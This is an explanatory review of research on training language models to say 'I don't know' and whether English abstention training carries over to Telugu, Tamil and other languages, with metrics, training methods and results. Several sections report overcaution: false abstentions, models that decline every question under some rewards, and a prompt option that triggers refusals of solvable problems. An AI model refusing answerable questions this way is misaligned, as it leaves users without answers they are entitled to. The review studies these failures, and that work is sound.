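# Whether Training a Language Model in English to Say "I Don't Know" Works in Other Languages

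## What abstention is, how it is scored, and what transfer would mean

In research on large language models, abstention means declining to answer a question because the answer would probably be wrong. The reply is usually some version of "I don't know". A model produces fluent text whether or not its training supplied the relevant fact, so an invented answer (a hallucination) tends to read much like a correct one. Developers can train a model to abstain instead, and most work on this has used English questions and refusals. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trains models of up to 7 billion parameters to abstain on questions about time, covers only English.

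A model might correctly answer "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" in English, but would name the wrong writer if it answered the same question in Telugu, a language of southern India ("ప్రైడ్ అండ్ ప్రెజుడిస్ నవలను ఎవరు రాశారు?"). This model should answer in English and decline in Telugu. If the question is instead about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, the model should decline in both languages. But if it learned to decline from English examples only, it may still name an author when asked in Telugu.

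### Declining for lack of knowledge

The word "abstention" is often used more broadly. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as any refusal to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: a defect in the query, a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, because more than one film has that title. No model could have learned the answer to the question about *Starlight Reverie*. A model should refuse a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, even if it could write one. Itai and colleagues tested two small models in English and found that these kinds of abstention have distinct but partly shared internal representations.

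A harmful request is still harmful after translation, but a model that can answer a question in one language may be unable to answer it in another, and which questions this affects varies by model. Evidence that safety refusals transfer to Telugu is therefore only indirect evidence about whether saying "I don't know" transfers.

Truthfulness, which means avoiding false assertions, is also a separate property. A model can become more truthful by abstaining, by knowing more, or by no longer repeating popular misconceptions. A model that declined every question would never assert anything false, but it would be useless.

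### Knowledge boundaries in more than one language

A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot. Where the boundary falls depends on how many phrasings of a question one allows. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one phrasing. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the parametric boundary, meaning what the model's parameters contain in some form. The outward boundary is narrower and falls within the parametric one, including only facts the model gets right under every phrasing tested. Facts it gets right under only some phrasings are "prompt-sensitive".

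If a Telugu translation counts as one more phrasing, then the authorship of *Pride and Prejudice* in the example is prompt-sensitive knowledge, because the model has it but a Telugu speaker cannot get at it. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi et al., 2024) distinguishes three tests for when a model should abstain: when the training data lacked the fact, when the parameters do not encode it, or when the output would be wrong. It chooses the last because users deal with outputs, not parameters. By that test, the model should decline to answer in Telugu, although recovering the fact from English would be better, and it has a separate knowledge boundary for each language. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan et al., 2025) warns that boundaries that differ between languages can produce inconsistent and unsafe outputs.

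Models tend to know less in languages with little text in their training data. Researchers call these languages low-resource and those with plenty of text high-resource. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sorts 26 languages other than English by their share of pretraining data, the bulk text from which a model first learns. Its eight high-resource languages include German, Chinese and Vietnamese, and its seven low-resource languages include Telugu, Bengali and Tamil. The label depends on the amount of text, so Bengali counts as low-resource even though it has more than 200 million native speakers.

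Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer means training a model in one language and testing it in another that the training did not include. Here, "zero-shot" refers only to the abstention training. A model tested in Telugu, for example, has usually been pretrained on some Telugu text, since it could not otherwise interpret the questions, but its abstention training included no Telugu examples of questions it should decline.

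### Four outcomes and the scores built on them

Each question ends in one of four ways, which Feng and colleagues label A to D in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*:

| | Answer is or would be right | Answer is or would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | A | C |
| Model declines | B | D |

A and D are the desired outcomes. C is a hallucination or some other error, and B is a false abstention, where the model declined a question it would have answered correctly. B and D cannot be observed directly because a declined question has no answer to grade. Feng and colleagues therefore have the model answer every question, then grade those answers to determine which questions it should have declined.

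With N for the total number of questions, the common scores are:

- Abstain accuracy = (A + D) / N, the share of questions on which the model did the right thing.
- Coverage = (A + C) / N, the share it answered.
- Reliable accuracy = A / (A + C), accuracy on the questions it answered.
- Effective reliability = (A − C) / N, right answers minus wrong ones, over all questions.

A further measure concerns confidence, the probability of being right that a model states or that researchers compute from its output. A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. To get the expected calibration error, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of answers in each bin:

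ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. A model that reports 0.8 confidence on every question and gets 70% right has an error of 0.10. If it reports the same 0.8 in Telugu and gets 40% right, the error is 0.40.

Low calibration error alone does not make abstention possible. If a model can answer 40 of 100 Telugu questions and reports a confidence of 0.4 on every one, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence does not distinguish the questions it can answer from those it cannot.

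### One hundred questions in English and Telugu

Suppose the same 100 questions exist in both languages, and a model can answer 70 of them in English and 40 in Telugu. The scores under several policies are:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Abstain accuracy | Coverage | Reliable accuracy | Effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, never declines | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
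| Telugu, never declines | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| English, declines 30, all rightly | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Telugu, declines 30, all rightly | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Telugu, declines 60, all rightly | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Telugu, declines everything | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | undefined | 0.00 |

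A model that never declines has no abstention skill in either language, yet its abstain accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.40 solely because it knows less in the second. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng and colleagues describe abstain accuracy as independent of a model's underlying performance. That is true of a perfect abstainer, which scores 1.00 however little it knows, but not in general. Their later multilingual paper reports that question-answering accuracy and abstain accuracy do not always rise and fall together across languages. This is a reason to measure both, but the two are still linked arithmetically.

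The link is easy to write down. Let q be the share of questions the model would get right, f the share of those that it wrongly declines, B / (A + B), and d the share of its would-be errors that it catches, D / (C + D). Then

abstain accuracy = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)d.

A model with the same skill in both languages, say f = 0.1 and d = 0.5, would still score 12 points lower in Telugu (0.66) than in English (0.78).

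Matching the English abstention rate is not successful transfer either. If the model declines 30 of 100 questions in each language, and would have answered all of them wrongly, coverage is 0.70 in both. But the model still answers 30 Telugu questions wrongly and no English ones, a difference that coverage alone does not show. It avoids all of its errors in English but only half in Telugu, where it would have to decline 60 questions to avoid them all.

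A rise in abstain accuracy also proves little in a language where the model knows little. In Telugu, declining every question scores 0.60, while declining none scores 0.40. Even declining 30 questions at random would raise the expected Telugu score from 0.40 to 0.46, but it would lower the English score from 0.70 to 0.58. Wen and colleagues advise against relying on any single metric, and their advice matters even more when comparing languages. It is probably most informative to report f and d together, because neither changes merely because the model knows less.

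Multiple-choice tests complicate the scoring because a model can be right by luck. If it guesses evenly among four options whenever it does not know the answer, 40 correct answers out of 100 correspond to about 20 known facts and 20 lucky guesses. In English, 70 correct answers correspond to about 60 known facts and 10 lucky guesses. If the model declines a question it would have guessed correctly, the scoring counts a false abstention, even though declining was sensible. This penalizes the model more in the language where it guesses more.

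### Signal, threshold and wording

For the habit to work in Telugu, three things have to carry over from English: a signal inside the model that separates questions it can answer from those it cannot, a threshold at which that signal leads to a refusal, and the wording of the refusal in the user's language. This division adapts one from Moon (2026), who argues in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that a model can follow a stated rule for abstaining only if it has a usable estimate of how likely it is to be right, applies the threshold to that estimate, and has an abstention reply available.

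The signal only has to rank questions, which requires the model's internal state to differ, on the whole, between questions it would get wrong and those it would get right. The model need not be able to report the signal as a number. If this ranking fails in Telugu, no adjustment elsewhere will help, because the model will decline more or less at random however often it declines.

The threshold turns the ranking into decisions, and where to set it depends on how harmful an error is. Moon states the rule as "answer only if the probability of being correct exceeds t". If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), then answering with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p > t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. Effective reliability subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so its threshold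 is one half. Abstain accuracy has the same threshold, since answering earns p on average and declining earns 1 − p. A hospital would presumably want a higher threshold.

Developers often use held-out questions to choose the confidence threshold that gives the fewest false abstentions and wrong answers combined (B + C). If those questions are all in English, the threshold is fitted to the model's confidence in English. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, found that confidence in low-resource languages can rise with little or no gain in accuracy. An English threshold would then let through errors in Telugu that it would have stopped in English, even if the ranking of answers by confidence stayed intact.

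The threshold can also differ by language within one model. In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. Two of the models were Llama versions that other developers had adapted to French or to Greek. When the prompt allowed the reply that a problem had no solution, each of these two models declined most often in its adapted language, and it also declined more solvable problems in that language. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues read this as a lower threshold for abstaining in that language. The pattern fits that reading, because a lower threshold would increase both correct and false refusals, although an unsolvable problem is not quite the same as a gap in knowledge.

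The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model abstains much more than the threshold it states. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions with the threshold t written into the prompt. At t = 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Xiao and colleagues give evidence of a related failure in several languages, where models have a usable signal that a question rests on a false premise but don't act on it in their replies until the prompt hints that the premise might be false.

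A model trained on English refusals might therefore have the signal and a suitable threshold in Telugu but still not have learned to write "నాకు తెలియదు" ("I don't know"). It might switch to English to decline, which is of little use to someone who does not read English. Or it might decline in good Telugu and get no credit, because researchers often detect refusals by matching key phrases, and their list may contain only English ones. Phrase matching makes mistakes even in the language its phrases were written for. On a random sample of 240 replies, Moon's rule-based grader agreed with the human-checked labels 83.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a language-model grader.

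## How models are trained to say "I don't know", and where the training language enters

Before training a model to abstain, developers have to find out which questions it should decline, and these differ from model to model. A person can recognize a request for lock-picking instructions by reading it, but can't tell by reading a trivia question whether a particular model will get it right. Developers therefore have the model answer the questions and grade its answers. Three families of methods start this way, almost always in English. Refusal-aware instruction tuning uses the grades to write target texts, preference optimization uses them to rank pairs of replies, and reinforcement learning turns them into rewards.

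### Refusal-aware instruction tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers gives a model an answer to imitate for every question, even one about a fact it never learned. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that this teaches models to guess. Their alternative, refusal-aware instruction tuning, has the model answer each training question once. Questions where its answer matches the reference answer go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set.

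The target text for both sets contains the correct answer, then a fixed question, "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?", and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. After training, the model answers and then says whether it is sure, so it reports its confidence rather than declining to answer. In a variant, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer, which is closer to saying "I don't know".

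A model can be right by luck, so a single answer is a crude test of what it knows. Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting questions by consistency. The model answered each question ten times, and they counted the half with the most varied answers as uncertain. Sorting this way requires no reference answers, which could help in languages with few question sets, although the target texts in this variant still included the correct answers.

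The English results come from models that are now old. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, trained to say "I don't know", scored 77.4 on subjects absent from its training, compared with 67.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar parts of another question set, a 7-billion-parameter model did worse with this training than with ordinary fine-tuning. On three sets of questions with no right answer, the larger model refused 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task.

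In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used ten of the model's answers to each question and called the share that were right the expected accuracy. In their simplest version, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. If none was right, they trained the model to reply, "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." Another version made a training example from each of the ten answers, replacing the wrong ones with refusals. A question the model got right nine times out of ten thus produced nine examples of answering and one of declining.

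"Alignment for Honesty" reports training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of English trivia. Its two main measures are roughly the share of questions the model declines among those it would otherwise get wrong, and the share it declines among those it could answer correctly. The honesty score is the average of the first share and 100% minus the second, so a model scores 50 out of 100 whether it declines every question or none.

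| Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA | d (%) | f (%) | Honesty score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that permits declining | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Trained, one right answer in ten counts as known | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Trained on all ten answers | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Even without a change of language, f rose to 24% when Yang and colleagues tested the last of these models on a different set of English questions, while d stayed near 65%. The model still caught most of its errors but declined far more questions that it could have answered.

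### Preference optimization

A target text shows a model what to write. A preference pair also shows it what to avoid. The most common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It minimizes

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) ) ]

Here x is the question, y₊ the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, E averages over the pairs, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

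At the start, the model's probabilities match its copy's, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.626. Each update pushes the two probabilities further apart, and pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

Nothing in the formula concerns abstention, so the pairs have to carry that information. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built theirs in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* as follows:

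1. The model answers a question ten times, and the share of right answers estimates its chance of being right.
2. If that share reaches a chosen target, the pair prefers a right answer to a refusal.
3. If the share falls below the target, the pair prefers a refusal to one of the model's wrong answers.

Suppose a model gets an English question right seven times out of ten. The pair trains it to answer if the target is 0.5 and to decline if the target is 0.75. Ten answers give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.14 when the true chance is 0.75, so the model will be trained to give the wrong response to many questions near the target. If the same model gets the Tamil version right twice out of ten, it should decline at either target, but a developer who samples only English answers won't know that.

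Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. When prompted to decline if unsure, their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model either answered correctly or declined a question it didn't know on 66.9% of TriviaQA questions. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals raised this rate to 74.8% but made the model too cautious, so its correct answers fell from 37.4% to 28.6% of all questions. DPO brought correct answers back up to 39.3% and raised the combined rate to 77.9%.

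On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, supervised fine-tuning scored higher than DPO (69.9% against 66.5%), the reverse of the TriviaQA result. By the ten-out-of-ten standard, the model could answer 45% of the TriviaQA questions but only 25% of those in Natural Questions. DPO had made the model more likely to answer, which helps when it can answer many of the questions and hurts when it can answer few, as in a low-resource language.

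Preference training can also distort a model's confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared methods on one 4-billion-parameter model, using pairs that favored correct answers and never a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning left confidence well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Moon found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9 percentage points between the supervised and preference stages of four open models. Once Moon corrected for the change of scale, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so the damage was to the threshold.

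### Reinforcement learning with a reward for declining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a grader scores each, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The size of the rewards determines when declining to answer scores higher, on average, than answering.

The scoring rule described earlier gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score from answering simplifies to

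(p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues proposed this rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) as an instruction to include in test questions, and the arithmetic is the same for rewards in training.

With t = 0.75, if a model has a 0.9 chance of answering a question correctly in English, answering earns (0.9 − 0.75)/0.25 = +0.6 on average. If its chance is 0.4 when the same question is in Tamil, answering earns (0.4 − 0.75)/0.25 = −1.4. The rule favors answering in English and declining in Tamil, so a model that estimates its chances correctly in each language needs no separate threshold per language. But if the model overestimates its chance in Tamil as 0.8, it will answer, expecting to gain 0.2, and lose 1.4 on average.

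In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a right answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same question. A refusal therefore beats the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), a refusal beats the average whenever the share of right answers among those attempted is below t. The model's own samples replace the known/unknown labels, and they stay up to date as the model changes. When Wei and colleagues scored a refusal the same as a wrong answer, refusals almost disappeared.

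On a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents, the method cut the wrong answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and right answers fell only slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Refusal-aware instruction tuning, also without documents, did much worse, with 39.5% wrong and 25.8% right.

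*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied r, the reward for declining to answer, on four-option medical exam questions. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining when p, the probability of being right, exceeds (1 + r)/2. The break-even column below gives this threshold.

| Reward for declining | Break-even chance | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined (%) | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined (%) |
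|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is consistent with the break-even calculation. At r = −0.5, the break-even chance of being right equals that of a blind guess among four options, and neither model declined any questions. At r = 0.3, Qwen declined selectively, while Granite declined every question.

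Granite's low starting accuracy helps explain its collapse. Before training it got 46.8% right and 53.2% wrong, so answering everything would earn about −0.06 per question. If a model at that level cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, declining everything is its best policy once r is 0 or more. Qwen started at 67.5% right, so answering everything earned it 0.35 per question, still slightly more than declining everything. The same model could be about as accurate as Qwen in English but only about as accurate as Granite in Tamil. Rewards that produce selective refusals when it is trained in English might then produce nothing but refusals when it is trained in Tamil.

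*KARL* (2026) attributes such collapses to groups of replies that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which under fixed rewards dominate what a model learns about abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of the collapse, part of which follows from comparing each reply's reward with the group average. When every reply in a group is a refusal, all have the same reward, so none beats the average and the rewards no longer push the model back toward answering.

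Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to refuse at all. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never declined to answer before training and never did afterward, because rewards can only strengthen replies that the model already produces. Jha and colleagues solved this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". This worked better than placing the refusals on questions the model had got wrong, perhaps because that method left the model refusing about 60% of the time after fine-tuning, and it never went back to answering more often. Rewarding refusals in Telugu would run into the same problem if the model never writes "నాకు తెలియదు" ("I don't know").

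Fixed rewards also commit a model to one confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that such a model cannot adapt to users who tolerate more or less risk, and instead trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. Wu and colleagues had tried this earlier, but their approach did not produce distinct behavior for different targets.

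### Implicit thresholds and stated ones

These methods would have an easier task if models already acted on some internal estimate of their chances of answering correctly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that they do. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions with no way to decline, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. They then added a fifth option for declining, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time.

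The model's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline, and had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or wording. At around 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or decline, although the prompt contained no number. That threshold probably depends on the prompt, which included advice to be cautious and a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

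To test whether confidence affects a model's decision to decline, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift toward high confidence. Yet its confidence only weakly predicted whether it was right, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence can evidently affect whether a model declines even when it is a poor predictor of accuracy, and the same could happen in a language the model handles poorly.

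Models are worse at following a threshold stated in the prompt. GPT-4o declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When instructed to answer if its confidence was above 46%, it still declined half the time at 80% confidence. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, and Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well.

The smaller open models in Moon's experiments hardly changed how often they abstained when the stated threshold changed. Even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right, they averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following the rule exactly). Moon then trained one of them, OLMo 3 7B, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the prompt. At 0.3, a threshold it had not seen in training, it should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered fewer (17% compared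 with 31%).

Training at four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but in both versions, whether the model said "I don't know" still depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the model trained on two thresholds answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words." If one harmless English sentence can make the model stop saying "I don't know" to most questions, a change of language might do so too.

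How a prompt offers the option to decline also has a large effect. *I-CALM* (2026) told models their payoffs, for example +1 for a right answer, +0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and found that the models responded much more to the reward for declining than to the penalty for errors. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to logic problems. On one set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 78% of the problems without the option but declined 42% when it was added. Since it had failed only 22% before, at least about half of its refusals were false abstentions, on problems it had previously solved. On medical and general science questions, the same option led to almost no refusals.

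### Where English enters

English can enter at four points: the questions, the labels, the refusal and the grader.

| Method | Questions | Source of known/unknown labels | Form of refusal | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | English benchmarks | One answer in English | "I am unsure" after the answer | Match with the reference answer |
| Yang and colleagues | TriviaQA | Ten answers in English | A fixed apology in English | English refusal phrases, text matching and ChatGPT |
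| Cheng and colleagues | TriviaQA | Ten answers in English | A fixed sentence in English | Text search for the answer and the refusal |
| Wei and colleagues | English benchmarks | None needed; compares sampled replies | "I don't know" | Automatic check of each reply |
| Jha and colleagues | Medical exam and mathematics questions in English | None needed; compares sampled replies | An "I don't know" option or boxed answer | Automatic check of the final answer |

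The labels are probably the most serious of these, because they record what one model knows in one language. Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of using another model's labels by training Llama 2 on labels from Mistral and Baichuan2, which had marked many more questions as unknown. Llama declined 43% of the questions it knew when trained on labels from its own answers, 61% with Mistral's labels, and 81% with Baichuan2's. Translating an English training set into Tamil and keeping the labels would tend to cause the opposite mistake, teaching the model to answer questions in Tamil when it knows the answers only in English.

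The form of the refusal affects what a test can show. A model can choose a letter on a multiple-choice test without writing any Telugu, so it could pass a Telugu version without having learned to decline in a Telugu sentence. In R-Tuning's original format, a developer could even leave the certainty question in English after a Telugu answer, and then only the signal and the threshold would have to transfer.

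A grader that recognizes only English refusals distorts test results, but it would do more harm in reinforcement learning. If it penalized a correct Telugu refusal as a wrong answer, training would make the model less likely to decline in Telugu.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

The strongest argument for transfer is that abstention training adds very little to a model. Zhang and colleagues argue that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining, and experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that confidence drives abstention even without special training. A few thousand English examples might simply teach a model to refuse when its confidence is low. In English, this behavior extends well beyond the training questions. One of the models that Yang and colleagues trained on trivia declined to answer 87% of 1,000 questions about scientific papers too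 recent for it to know, compared with 29% for the same model when it was prompted but not trained. If a model's confidence drops along with its knowledge in Tamil, the confidence threshold it learned in English should make it refuse there too.

The strongest argument against transfer is that a model can learn to decline the right English questions without using its own confidence. Most models do worse on obscure people and minor events, so a model could learn to decline questions that look hard. Moon's OLMo 3 model seems to have done something like this. When trained on labels based on its own answers, it chose which questions to decline no better than a version trained on another model's labels, and Moon describes what it learned as a "difficulty prior" and not self-knowledge. A Qwen model did benefit from labels based on its own answers, so models can avoid this shortcut. A model that takes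 it will still decline questions about obscure people in Telugu, but it will answer a question about Jane Austen, which looks easy in any language, whether or not it can name her in Telugu.

Even a reliable confidence signal may need a new threshold when the questions change. Moon converted one model-generated confidence score into a probability of being right, using the answers to TriviaQA, and then applied the same conversion to another English trivia set. With the threshold at t = 0.75, the policy scored worse there than declining every question. Since a threshold can fail on a second set of English trivia, there is little reason to assume that one chosen in English will work in Telugu.

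The two cases differ on questions that the model can answer in English but not in the other language. In the earlier example of a model that can answer 70 of 100 questions in English and 40 in Telugu, suppose those 40 are among the 70. If the model has learned only which questions are hard in English, it will at best decline the 30 that it cannot answer in either language and get another 30 wrong in Telugu. If it relies on a good sense of its own chances of being right, it will decline all 60 that it cannot answer in Telugu. A test of transfer should therefore report separately on the questions that the model can answer only in English.

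## Direct tests of abstention and truthfulness training outside English

The most direct experiment would use only English questions to train a model to abstain, then ask it comparable questions in another language, such as Telugu. Published experiments of this kind seem rare. The closest studies use questions about a supplied text or train models to be truthful rather than to abstain, and the largest study doesn't state its training language.

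### Nine abstention methods in 26 languages

In their multilingual paper, Feng and colleagues compared nine existing ways of getting a model to abstain, most of them developed on English, using three sets of multiple-choice questions. M-MMLU contains the MMLU exam questions, and M-Hellaswag asks how an everyday scene most plausibly continues. Both are machine translations from English into 26 languages. The third set, Belebele, tests reading comprehension. Each language had about 200 questions for tuning and 800 for testing. The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, an open model trained to follow instructions in many languages.

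The table gives average abstain accuracy, first in high-resource languages and then in low-resource ones. The two methods based on token probabilities need access that was not available for GPT-4.

| Method | When the model abstains | GPT-4, M-MMLU | GPT-4, M-Hellaswag | Aya-13B, M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Its answer's probability is below a threshold | n/a | n/a | 0.567 / 0.542 |
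| Temperature scaling | The same, after rescaling the probabilities | n/a | n/a | 0.547 / 0.495 |
| Stated confidence | The probability it states is below a threshold | 0.432 / 0.487 | 0.536 / 0.376 | 0.613 / 0.486 |
| INSTRUCT | Its fine-tuning leads it to write a refusal | 0.789 / 0.473 | 0.656 / 0.330 | 0.539 / 0.404 |
| Self-reflection | It judges its own answer false | 0.686 / 0.589 | 0.658 / 0.449 | 0.410 / 0.337 |
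| More information | It says it needs more information | 0.694 / 0.619 | 0.386 / 0.515 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Back-translation | It abstains on an English translation | 0.764 / 0.621 | 0.538 / 0.576 | 0.450 / 0.390 |
| Self-consistency | Too few of its repeated attempts agree | 0.735 / 0.591 | 0.759 / 0.566 | 0.609 / 0.607 |
| Conflict | A passage for another answer changes its mind | 0.730 / 0.589 | 0.639 / 0.550 | 0.564 / 0.564 |

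INSTRUCT is the only one of the nine methods that fine-tunes the model to abstain. With GPT-4 on M-MMLU, it scored highest of the seven usable methods in high-resource languages and lowest in low-resource ones. On M-Hellaswag, it again scored lowest in low-resource languages, at 0.330.

Those low scores are worse than a fixed policy could achieve. The scores for answering everything and declining everything add up to 1, so one of them is at least 0.5, although a developer would have to know which to pick. In Malayalam, GPT-4 with INSTRUCT chose correctly between answering and declining on only 16% of M-Hellaswag questions. Sampling error is far too small to explain this, since the standard error for one language is under two percentage points with 800 questions.

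Scores also differ widely among the low-resource languages, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 with INSTRUCT scored 0.566 in Bengali on M-MMLU, 0.481 in Telugu and 0.363 in Tamil. On M-Hellaswag, it scored 0.552 in Bengali, 0.272 in Telugu and 0.186 in Tamil. Across all models, datasets and methods, Tamil and Malayalam were the hardest of the seven, which Feng and colleagues attribute to their small share of pretraining data.

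When asked to state its confidence, Aya gave varied and useful numbers in high-resource languages. In low-resource languages it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so abstaining below a confidence threshold could not help.

### The training behind INSTRUCT

INSTRUCT's fall would be evidence of failed transfer if Feng and colleagues trained it only in English, but they do not say in their multilingual paper which language they used. They refer readers to their earlier study of English, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, for details of the methods.

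In that study, Feng and colleagues had a model answer a held-out set of questions and graded the answers. They kept each correct answer as a training target and replaced each wrong one with "sorry, I don't have enough knowledge to answer this question." Every training example began with an instruction telling the model to give this reply when it lacked the knowledge. The method is therefore close to the simplest form of refusal-aware tuning.

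INSTRUCT can work well in English. On the original Hellaswag, it gave ChatGPT an abstain accuracy of 0.751, the highest of any method tested with that model. The published scores imply that ChatGPT declined about 62% of the questions it would have got wrong and 18% of those it would have got right.

For the multilingual results, Feng and colleagues may have tuned on English and tested in every language, which would be zero-shot transfer. But they set aside 200 tuning questions in each language, so they may have tuned separately in each. If so, the scores fell despite training examples in the user's own language, and translating the training data would not have prevented the drop.

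It is also unclear whether they tuned GPT-4. The appendix to the English study describes fine-tuning only ChatGPT, although the results include INSTRUCT scores for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4's scores might reflect only the instruction to decline when it lacks knowledge, not training.

Even if the training was in English, the change of language may not explain poor results in other languages. When Feng and colleagues trained INSTRUCT on one English dataset or model and tested it on another, still in English, abstain accuracy dropped by as much as 33.8%.

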